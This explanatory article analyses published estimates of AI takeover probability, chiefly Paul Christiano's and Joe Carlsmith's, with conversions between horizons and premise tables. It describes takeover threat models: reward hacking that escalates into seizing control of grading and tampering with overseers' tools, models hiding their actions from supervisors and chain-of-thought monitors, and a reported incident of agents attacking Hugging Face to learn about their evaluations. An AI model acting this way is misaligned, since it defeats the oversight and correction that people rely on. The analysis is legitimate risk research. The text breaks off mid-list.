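# Estimates of a 50 percent chance that AI takes over in the next model generation, and what such numbers rest on

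## What a takeover probability says

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals gain lasting control over what happens on Earth, and humans can no longer stop them. Researchers have argued for years about how likely this is. In 2026 several of them, including some who work at the companies building the most capable systems, publicly gave estimates from 10 percent to about 50 percent for the chance of a takeover or of human extinction through AI. They worry about the successors of today's AI models, the trained programs behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A strong version of the worry is that the next generation of these models has a 50 percent chance of taking over.

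Nobody appears to have given a 50 percent chance of AI takeover in the next model generation in the press up to early December 2026, though a forum post or technical paper may contain that estimate. The closest statement comes from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he speaks of something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast as they can. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period as three years.

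Readers can easily mistake such statements for claims about the next model generation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* conveyed how such odds sound outside the laboratories by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for "the next generation of aircraft". A decade may be a fair stand-in for a generation of airliners, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a ten-year estimate covers many model generations.

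### Which event, by when, and on what assumption

These numbers are informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe. People differ on which catastrophe they mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the usual candidates as human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page charting self-reported figures, separates four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, end or permanently subjugate humanity, escape human control, or make things go very badly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was answering the last and vaguest of these when he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which would be hard to check against events. EleutherAI, an AI research group, uses the term for takeover alone and reports answers from under 1 percent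 to over 99 percent. Because people use the term so loosely, some of that spread probably comes from their answering different questions.

Christiano defines takeover more exactly than most. Under his definition, AI systems with goals would be in control as humans are today, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require it.

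Humans might survive an AI takeover, and they might die out without one if people used AI to make a biological weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* treats such misuse and loss of control as the two broad paths that experts fear. An estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't set a lower or upper limit on the risk of takeover. Someone who gives takeover a 50 percent chance, and thinks one takeover in five would kill everyone, puts the chance of extinction through takeover at 10 percent. If one person gave the 50 percent figure and another gave the 10 percent figure, they would seem to disagree by a factor of five even if they held the same view.

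Christiano gave two numbers in one podcast interview in 2023, a "50-50 chance of doom" and 10 to 20 percent for a takeover in which many or most humans die. The headline of Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) attached the lower figure to conquest and left out the deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints for this reason, and warns that estimates cannot be combined directly if they differ in endpoint, time horizon or underlying conditions. Averaging a takeover figure with an extinction figure does not give the probability of either outcome.

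An estimate's horizon is the period within which the event must happen. A longer horizon can raise the probability but not lower it, so a figure without a horizon is nearly meaningless. Globaia converts several forecasts for the year 2100 into yearly risks, but has to leave out the 10 percent from a survey of AI researchers because the survey set no date. Other horizons depend on a milestone rather than a date. Christiano's 50-50 estimate from 2023 applied to the time "shortly after" AI reaches human level, so comparing it with a three-year figure requires a separate forecast of when that will be. The next-generation claim has the same kind of horizon, because it depends on when a company finishes a product.

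A takeover probability also depends on which moment counts as the takeover. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, an issue of his newsletter on AI, calls it unlikely but realistic that humanity passes a "point of no return" during 2027. Such a moment might not seem important at the time. One model could do the decisive damage, for example by tampering with its successor's training, and the successor could later visibly take control. Two forecasters who watched this happen could disagree about which generation had taken over.

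A conditional estimate is a probability that applies only if something else is true. Christiano's 50 percent estimate assumes that development follows the fastest and easiest path. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because he does not expect developers to go quite that fast. Calculating the overall risk also requires estimates of how likely that path is and how large the risk is on other paths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 50 percent on the fastest path and 10 percent on any other, and that the chance of the fastest path is 40 percent. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 percent.

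The next-generation claim depends on somebody building and running the next generation, which is less certain than it was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside and around both companies over whether to stop releasing their strongest models to the public and whether to train new ones at all.

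### Whose number it is

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, while a frequency is how often something has happened. A woman who wonders whether a friend's new restaurant will still be open in three years can look up what share of new restaurants in the city lasted that long, which is a frequency. She then adjusts that share for what she knows about the rent and her friend's cooking, and the result is her credence. Another friend with the same statistics may reach a different credence without either of them making an arithmetical mistake.

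No comparable statistics exist for AI takeover. Christiano says there is no quantitative model to turn to and no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, that would show whether the probability is 10 percent or 50 percent. He calls any number "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise finds no standard method for calculating p(doom). Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that people who give such figures are making a wild guess.

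A credence still has to obey the rules of probability, and this matters most for a figure of 50 percent, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Axios observes that inside a laboratory even a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who applies a 50 percent chance afresh to each new generation is committed to 75 percent over two generations and 87.5 percent over three, so 50 percent cannot express "no idea" for every period.

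A single outcome will not settle who was right. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects critics to declare today's forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without upheaval, and compares the case with the 2016 US election. Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance when others gave Hillary Clinton a 99 percent chance; had she won, Silver would have deserved to lose some credibility, but not much. Suppose one person gives the next generation a 50 percent chance of taking over, another gives it 1 percent, and no takeover happens. The first person gave that outcome a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.99, so it favours the second estimate by about two to one. If both repeat their estimates and three generations pass without a takeover, the ratio grows to nearly eight to one. Quiet years would therefore weaken an estimate of 50 percent per generation faster than they would weaken most estimates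 with a horizon of 2100.

### How long a generation lasts

A model generation is the step from one leading model to its successor, and its length depends on which releases one counts. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about 13 months later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two months later. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, was already calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

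Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. He judged another point release, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best choice for the hardest tasks but not obviously better than Opus 5.5 for daily work. Whether a model could take over depends on its capabilities and goals, and a company can change the version number without changing either very much.

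A date or a named capability would make a better horizon for a forecast than the next public release. According to Mills, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, so the "next generation" may mean the next product or a system that already exists. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training. If the companies did reserve their best models for their own use, a forecaster who counted releases would record no new generation even while more capable systems were running internally.

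### Converting between three years and one generation

Comparing a figure for three years with a figure for one generation takes a conversion, and the simplest one assumes that the risk is equally high at every moment. Let p be the probability of a takeover within a period T. The chance of getting through the whole period without one is 1 − p. At a constant rate, the chance of getting through a shorter stretch g is that number raised to the power g/T, because the chances for all the stretches have to multiply back to 1 − p. The probability of a takeover during one generation of length g is therefore

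1 − (1 − p)^(g/T)

If the risk is constant over time, a 50 percent chance of takeover within 36 months implies a chance of 1 − 0.5^(13/36), or about 22 percent, for a 13-month model generation. The same formula can convert a probability for one generation into one for a longer period.

| Starting claim | Per two-month generation | Per 13-month generation | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent over three years | 4 percent | 22 percent | 50 percent |
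| 50 percent per 13-month generation | 10 percent | 50 percent | 85 percent |
| 50 percent per two-month generation | 50 percent | 99 percent | over 99.99 percent |

A 50 percent chance of takeover in the next model generation is thus a much stronger claim than a 50 percent chance over three years, even if only major releases count as generations. If every point release counts, the claim implies that takeover is almost certain within about a year, which hardly anyone believes.

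There are good reasons to think the rate is not constant. Takeover requires abilities that a model either has or lacks. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios, today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. If that is right, the risk stays near zero for a while and may then jump with a single model. The jump could be steep if AI systems come to do most of the research that improves AI. Christiano calls it "quite likely" that developers would lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion of this kind, in podcast remarks reproduced in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Most of the risk would then fall in the generation that sets off the explosion.

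His own figures suggest that the risk rises over time. EconoTimes reports 10 percent within one year and near 50 percent within three, whereas a constant yearly risk would put about 21 percent in the first year. If both figures rested on the same assumptions, the risk in the second and third years would have to be about 25 percent each, given no takeover before then. The assumptions may differ, since only the three-year estimate is stated as conditional on AI companies failing to take proactive steps. Precautions could also make the risk fall with each generation of models.

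A subtler problem with the constant rate is that it treats the generations as independent. Much of the doubt is about facts that all generations share, such as whether present training methods produce systems that would seize power once they could. Someone evenly split between thinking these methods do produce such systems and thinking they never will might give 50 percent to the first generation able to try. If that generation passed without a takeover, she would lean towards the second view and lower her figure for the next one. In the extreme case, her three-year probability stays at 50 percent, and the 85 percent in the table is far too high for her.

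The probability of a takeover over a longer period is at least as high as the probability over any part of it. Someone who gives 50 percent for a 13-month model generation must therefore give at least 50 percent for the three years that include it. But someone who gives 50 percent for three years can give 50 percent for the first 13 months only by assigning no probability to a takeover in the following 23. Christiano says that much of the risk comes later, so the best-known 50 percent estimate of 2026 implies a chance below 50 percent for the next generation.

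## Paul Christiano's estimate of an even chance within three years

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", which he called his most important sentence. At OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique that made ChatGPT possible. He then led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He gave the lectures as a private individual.

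In the text he published with Wiblin, Christiano warns that any number is subjective, then gives an even chance for the fastest and easiest path of development. He calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

The coin-flip sentence contains no date. The three years come from the opening sentence, and Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, combined the two sentences in his account of the evening. That is the natural reading, because Christiano was explaining his opening claim when he mentioned the coin flip. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, attached the coin flip to "the next year or so", which does not fit the figures Christiano gave in an interview published the same day.

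In that interview, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast titled *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked how large the risk was over the coming months. Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. He put it significantly above 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development did not slow.

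| Christiano's estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something like a coin flip | Takeover | Three years, from context | Fastest and easiest development |
| Exceptionally high, no number | Takeover | Three years, from context | Realistic policy responses |
| Nearer 10 percent than 1 percent | Takeover | One year | None stated |
| Significantly more than 10 percent | Takeover | One year | Full speed, no precautions that slow development |
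| About one third | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown |

### Automated AI research

Christiano's argument for these numbers begins with how quickly AI could improve. AI companies increasingly use their own models to do AI research, which increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into the next models. Those models can then do even better research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Christiano thinks it could produce ten years of progress in one year.

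His precedent is mathematics, where AI systems produced a surge of results during October 2026 that he ranks above the previous decade's advances. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports hundreds of results in about a month from systems built by OpenAI and Anthropic. In the second lecture, he asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by a shortage of computing power, but it also attracts more money and attention because automating AI research is a major goal for the companies.

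The difference in messiness could matter a great deal. A second mathematician, or a computer, can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas someone who proposes a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. In podcast remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Christiano answers with measurements of the field itself, citing findings from Anthropic and from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. He reads them as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past six to 12 months. That estimate already allows for diminishing returns and limits on computing power. It did not surprise Mowshowitz, because it matched benchmark trends and what employees of the companies had been saying. Patel asked why revenue growth was slowing if the pace of progress had doubled.

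A doubled pace of progress is still far short of ten years' progress in one, but the three-year claim requires much less than that. Christiano told his audience that if progress since 2018 is any guide, four years from now the world could have billions of AI systems that think far faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything. To get there in three years, progress only has to run a third faster than its average since 2018. If the pace doubled and then stayed level, it would take two years, and getting there in one year would require four times the average pace. One can therefore doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming and still accept Christiano's three-year horizon, but his one-third chance of superintelligence within a year depends on a large further acceleration.

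### Training that rewards high scores

Fast progress would not by itself threaten human control if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended. Christiano doubts that they will, because of how reinforcement learning works. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. The grader, which may be a person or another program, can miss cheating, and training then strengthens it. Penalties reduce only the cheating that graders catch and favour the cheating they overlook, so models sometimes respond by cheating more cleverly.

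He sees the same pattern in an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the code-hosting site Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports that the attack led him to ask what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that such a failure would end in an irreversible loss of control.

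Cheating on tests could lead to takeover because, on a hard enough task, the surest way to a high score is to control the grading. Anyone who might notice this and correct the score becomes an obstacle, so a capable system would do better if it had tampered with the tools those people rely on, or if fewer people were paying attention. In Christiano's scenario, an AI system gets control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and its power grows faster and faster until humans no longer matter.

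Mowshowitz broadly shares Christiano's worry but lists several ways the scenario could end before a takeover. The system might get its high score and not seek control of anything else. It might hold back because of the risks to itself. Humans might notice while the damage was still easy to repair. He suspects that many people do not believe such an incident could escalate, and that this is the real point of disagreement.

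Christiano's argument works only if training produces a system with a lasting goal, or something close to it. A system whose only goal is a high score on its current task has no reason to keep control once the task is over, but one whose goal is to keep its score high has a lasting reason to stop people from correcting it. The cheating that developers have seen so far is compatible with either goal. Billions of copies of one model add less danger than they seem to, because they would probably share the same goals and so would not be separate chances for something to go wrong.

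Some critics reject the whole idea rather than one of its steps. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a conversation published by Mounk, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan calls existential risk from AI "a made-up risk" that owes its prominence to science fiction, and he ranks it with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. Mounk replied that AI systems already cheat, cover their tracks and coordinate with one another in ways their makers never intended. His reply has some force, because people have observed AI systems misbehaving on a small scale and have no such evidence about aliens. Kaplan also takes existential risk to mean wiping out humanity, which is narrower than takeover. Gary Marcus, a researcher and prominent sceptic, likewise focuses on extinction, and sees no credible short-term scenario for it, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*.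 Someone could agree with Marcus and still think it fairly likely that AI systems take control and leave most people alive.

### Fixes that work in part

Christiano also argues that the remedies developers plan for these problems may fail. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, an interview from October, he calls RLHF, which he helped to invent, "extremely difficult to scale" and expects it to break down at some point. RLHF relies on people judging what a model has done, and he expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow. People would then have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems.

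Developers can also have a less capable model supervise a more capable one, or monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Christiano says nobody has yet shown that either will work on very powerful systems. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he runs, is looking for a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts its chance of success nearer 10 percent than 50.

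According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence. The overall odds could still be better than even, because developers can use several approaches at once. Suppose they have three, each with a 40 percent chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. If they share a weakness that makes them all succeed or fail together, the chance is 60 percent. Such a weakness is easy to imagine, since a model that had learned to hide what it was doing could get past both its supervisor and the people reading its reasoning. The overall odds may therefore depend more on how much the approaches' weaknesses overlap than on how well any one approach works.

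In Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task as intended) to help for up to the next few model generations. Beyond that, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Humans would then be taking advice on control from systems whose own reliability was in doubt. But if he is right about the next few generations, a takeover by the immediate successor to today's models would have to happen while these measures still helped somewhat.

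### Why humans might lose, and why they might not stop it

A system that tried to take over would also have to succeed. Christiano devoted his second lecture to the advantages AI systems would have, beginning with their numbers and speed. Current systems can carry out complex cyberattacks. More capable ones could also use political manipulation and new kinds of weapons, and commandeer robots and drones.

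In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate Shapira hosted on his show, the security entrepreneur Zack Korman said that humanity would easily defeat "a country of Einsteins in a data center". When Shapira changed the opponent to a billion minds running at ten times human speed, Korman still backed humanity. An intelligence confined to a data centre has no experience of factories, armies or elections, which supports Korman's view. Christiano, discussing this point with Patel, argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have a mix of abilities that left humans very little chance. Nobody can settle the question from past cases, because humans have never faced a more intelligent opponent of this sort.

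In his better argument, Korman expects security failures to do real harm before they do irreversible harm, and he expects people to learn from them. Shapira objected that Korman was imagining a person with a big red button at each AI company, and that Shapira saw no such person. Korman replied that the warning could come from another company, and that if the developer could no longer stop its own systems, the US president could order a drone strike.

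Christiano gives several reasons why people might not press the button. Any person, company or country that gave up powerful AI while others kept it would put itself at risk. Shutting the systems down would take agreement among many people, and the systems could interfere with the attempt to reach it. Theft makes this worse, because if a rival stole a dangerous model that a company was holding back, the company could no longer safely pause and the model would be in less careful hands. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Christiano therefore wants the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly a year. He admits that few people share this view.

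Mowshowitz accepts the point about theft and doubts that any company could protect a model from a determined state once it was running across the world's commercial data centres. But he thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up on their own during a pause. If he is right about that, a long pause would be less damaging than the companies fear, provided they could keep their models secret.

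Events in 2026 support half of Korman's argument, since a failure that did limited harm came first and alarmed people. The other half requires people to respond strongly enough before systems become much more capable, which depends on how much time they have. Korman would have a strong case if progress took decades. But if AI research sped up tenfold, a company might have only weeks between a warning and a system it could not stop.

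### Whether the figures agree with one another

None of these steps comes with a probability, so the even chance cannot be calculated from the argument. One can still check whether Christiano's numbers are compatible. If takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of takeover within a year is the chance of superintelligence within a year multiplied by the chance of takeover if it arrives. With the chance of superintelligence at one third, each possible figure for takeover within a year implies a figure for the chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives.

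| Chance of takeover within one year | Implied chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 33 percent | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 150 percent, which is impossible |

A 50 percent chance of takeover within a year would therefore contradict his estimate for superintelligence. His actual figure of about 10 percent implies that takeover would follow superintelligence in about 30 percent of cases.

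That 30 percent is best read as a minimum, because his one-third chance of superintelligence applies only if nobody slows down, while his 10 percent chance of takeover appears to be an overall estimate that allows for a slowdown. If the overall chance of superintelligence within a year were only one in five, a 10 percent chance of takeover would mean that half of those cases ended in takeover.

If development goes at full speed and superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, the chance that it arrives within three years is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent. For the chance of takeover to reach 50 percent over the same period, takeover would have to follow in about 71 percent of those cases. At that rate, the one-year takeover risk at full speed is 24 percent. These figures fit surprisingly well with what Christiano told Patel. He put the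 one-year risk at full speed significantly above 10 percent, and he called it quite likely that humans would lose control during a rapid intelligence explosion. If a slowdown removed all of the one-year risk, his overall 10 percent would imply about a 42 percent chance that developers go at full speed.

So the numbers are consistent with one another, although consistency is a weak test for figures as loose as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". They could still all be too high or too low.

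Christiano also told the audience at the first lecture that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, compared this with the leading causes of death in the United States, the first of which is heart disease. If heart disease would account for a fifth of deaths in the absence of AI deaths, an AI accident is the more likely cause only if its probability exceeds one sixth, or about 17 percent. A 50 percent chance of takeover would produce that figure if a takeover had about a one in three chance of killing any given person. Christiano calls it reasonably likely that many people would die, so the remark is roughly consistent with his other statements, though it covers a whole lifetime rather than three years.

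The ceiling of one third disappears if AI systems could take over without being superintelligent. Let a be the chance of a takeover if superintelligence arrives within the year, and b the chance if it does not. The total is then

(1/3) × a + (2/3) × b

If b is 5 percent, a total of 10 percent requires an a of only 20 percent. A total of 50 percent is also possible, but b would have to be 25 percent even if superintelligence always led to takeover, and about 40 percent if a were 71 percent. One would have to believe that systems short of superintelligence had a good chance of overpowering every government on Earth within 12 months.

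How large b could be depends partly on what "superintelligence" means. Patel describes the one third as the chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". If superintelligence means any system with that much power, b is close to zero by definition. If it means being better than humans at almost everything, a system that was bad at physical work could fall short and still be superb at hacking and persuasion. Such a system might gain control through companies and human allies, as in Christiano's scenario. That route would probably take time, so it adds more to a three-year estimate than to a one-year one.

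Christiano's one-year figure also gives a better estimate for the next model generation than his three-year figure. Spreading a 50 percent risk evenly over three years gave about 22 percent for a 13-month generation, while starting from 10 percent within one year gives about 11 percent. If takeover requires superintelligence, it cannot be more likely than superintelligence itself, which has about a 36 percent chance of arriving within 13 months at the rate implied by the one-third estimate.

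Anyone defending 50 percent for the next generation would have to disagree with Christiano. They could hold that the next generation will probably be superintelligent and, if so, will probably take over. For the product of those probabilities to be 50 percent, each would have to be at least 50 percent, or about 71 percent if they were equal. Or they could hold that much less capable systems would be enough for a takeover.

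### Earlier figures and other researchers

In 2023, Christiano put the chance of a takeover with mass deaths at 10 to 20 percent and the chance of doom more broadly at about 50 percent. His 2026 "coin flip" is for takeover alone, so comparing it with the earlier 50 percent would wrongly suggest that he had not changed his mind. His number for takeover has gone from between 10 and 20 percent to about 50 percent, although even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2023 estimate specified deaths and the 2026 estimate assumes the fastest possible development.

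Christiano's timelines have clearly shortened. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview on preventing an AI takeover, they were 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. He now gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a single year, and says the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress. His argument is much older. Christiano (2023) presented a version of it to a workshop in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, introducing it as "a little bit on the crazier end". Mowshowitz thinks he could have described nearly the same world in 2016, apart from the dates. The argument's age counts slightly in its favour, since Christiano did not make it up to explain this year's incidents. It also means that most of the recent rise in his estimate must come from faster progress and the behaviour of current models, and he could be misreading both.

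Geoffrey Irving told Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, that the chance of human extinction was about half, which is a similar number for a worse event. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an interview with Tom Reed, recorded in June 2026, he said he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He thought that the companies' plans for controlling it could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He also expected a "phase shift" as models passed human intelligence, so good behaviour in today's models would be weak evidence of how their successors would behave. If he thinks extinction would come through takeover, his probability of takeover must be at least as high, and higher still if he thinks some takeovers would leave survivors. He probably doesn't place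 this risk in the next generation, because he expected superintelligence between roughly mid-2028 and mid-2029, well over 13 months after the interview.

On 26 November 2026, the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic considered whether AI would destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030 if nobody slowed development, a condition much like Christiano's. He also gave a 5 to 20 percent chance of severe disruption or takeover by the end of 2027. That 13-month period is closer to one model generation, as it matches the interval between OpenAI's last two major releases. Because the range includes severe disruption short of takeover, his figure for takeover alone can be at most 20 percent and is probably lower.

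## Multiplying premises: Joe Carlsmith's report and later quantitative models

Christiano gives an overall probability of takeover without putting numbers on the steps of his argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got about 5 percent by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

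Multiplying like this is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. For three premises the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a traveller will miss her flight if both of her trains are late, and each train is late 10 percent of the time. A late train often means trouble on the line, so suppose also that her second train is late in 60 percent of the cases where her first is late. Her risk of missing the flight is then 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent. Multiplying the two 10 percent figures would give only 1 percent, because it ignores the link between the delays.

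### Six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and can predict fairly accurately what would follow from gaining power over people.

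| Premise, assuming those above it are true | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: by 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80 percent | 52 percent |
| Difficulty: safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40 percent | 21 percent |
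| Harm: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 14 percent |
| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95 percent | 5.1 percent |

Carlsmith's figure for takeover is 5.4 percent, because a takeover has happened if his Disempowerment premise is true. He and the people who responded to him after 2021 mostly quote the figure for catastrophe.

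He gave Difficulty only 40 percent, even though he expected fully aligned systems to be very hard to build. A system only has to be safe in the situations it will actually face, and developers can limit its abilities and monitor it. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system deceived its testers. He gave Disempowerment 40 percent because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing control.

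Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Low values for the premises gave a product of about 1 percent, and high values gave about 40 percent, which is still below an even chance over a period of almost 50 years. He regarded the product as a lower bound because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this.

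The later figure of more than 10 percent is harder to examine. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, looked for revised values of the individual premises and found none. Treating Feasibility and Incentives as certain, while keeping Carlsmith's original values for the other four premises, would come close, at 9.9 percent.

### Other people's answers to the same questions

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen or so people to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters among the reviewers. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

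One reviewer was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff are among the most pessimistic people in the field. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called 5 percent much too low. He gave off-the-cuff probabilities for all six premises and for a shorter version of the argument with three premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
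|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65 percent | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| Incentives | 80 percent | 90 percent | 100 percent |
| Difficulty | 40 percent | 58 percent | 90 percent |
| Harm | 65 percent | 25 percent | 95 percent |
| Disempowerment | 40 percent | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| Catastrophe | 95 percent | 40 percent | 100 percent |
| Product of the six | 5 percent | 0.2 percent | 69 percent |
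| Overall estimate | about 5 percent | 1 percent | above 77 percent |

The products differ by a factor of more than 300, so agreeing on the premises does not bring people close to agreeing on the risk. The table does show where they disagree. Soares and the superforecasters are five points apart on Feasibility and ten on Incentives, but they differ by a factor of 19 on Disempowerment. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about everything up to the point where misaligned systems are available and tempting to use, but far more confident that people would then contain the damage.

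Carlsmith's reasons for hope resemble theirs. He pointed out that a few nuclear accidents had greatly reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and he expected a frightening AI failure to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements. Soares replied that Covid-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, had not even brought an end to research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a warning on that scale might never come.

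Carlsmith replied with a hypothetical case in which an AI system crashes the financial system, kills 50 million people and is stopped only when governments turn off the internet. He could not believe that companies would respond by making the next system smarter. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he thought events were too unlikely to fall within so narrow a range. Carlsmith accepted part of the argument and said he had been thinking about revising his value for Disempowerment, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one where humans are losing control altogether.

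The superforecasters' answers also depended on wording. They put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 80 percent, but the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then at only 40 percent. These answers are compatible because an APS system needs to beat humans only at some powerful tasks. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6 percent, assuming AGI arrived by 2070. Carlsmith moved only a little towards their estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.

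### What an even chance requires

For six equally likely premises to multiply to 50 percent, each must have a probability of 0.5^(1/6), or about 89 percent. Some can be lower if others are higher, but none can be below 50 percent. Carlsmith assigns 40 percent to both Difficulty and Disempowerment, and either value alone keeps the product below 50 percent. Soares's six values average 94 percent.

All of these answers cover the decades up to 2070, whereas the next-generation claim covers about a year. A takeover by the next generation of models needs four things to be true:

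- Ability: the new models are capable enough to overpower human institutions.
- Misalignment: they have ends that their developers did not intend, and power would help them achieve those ends.
- Attempt: they get an opportunity to take control and use it.
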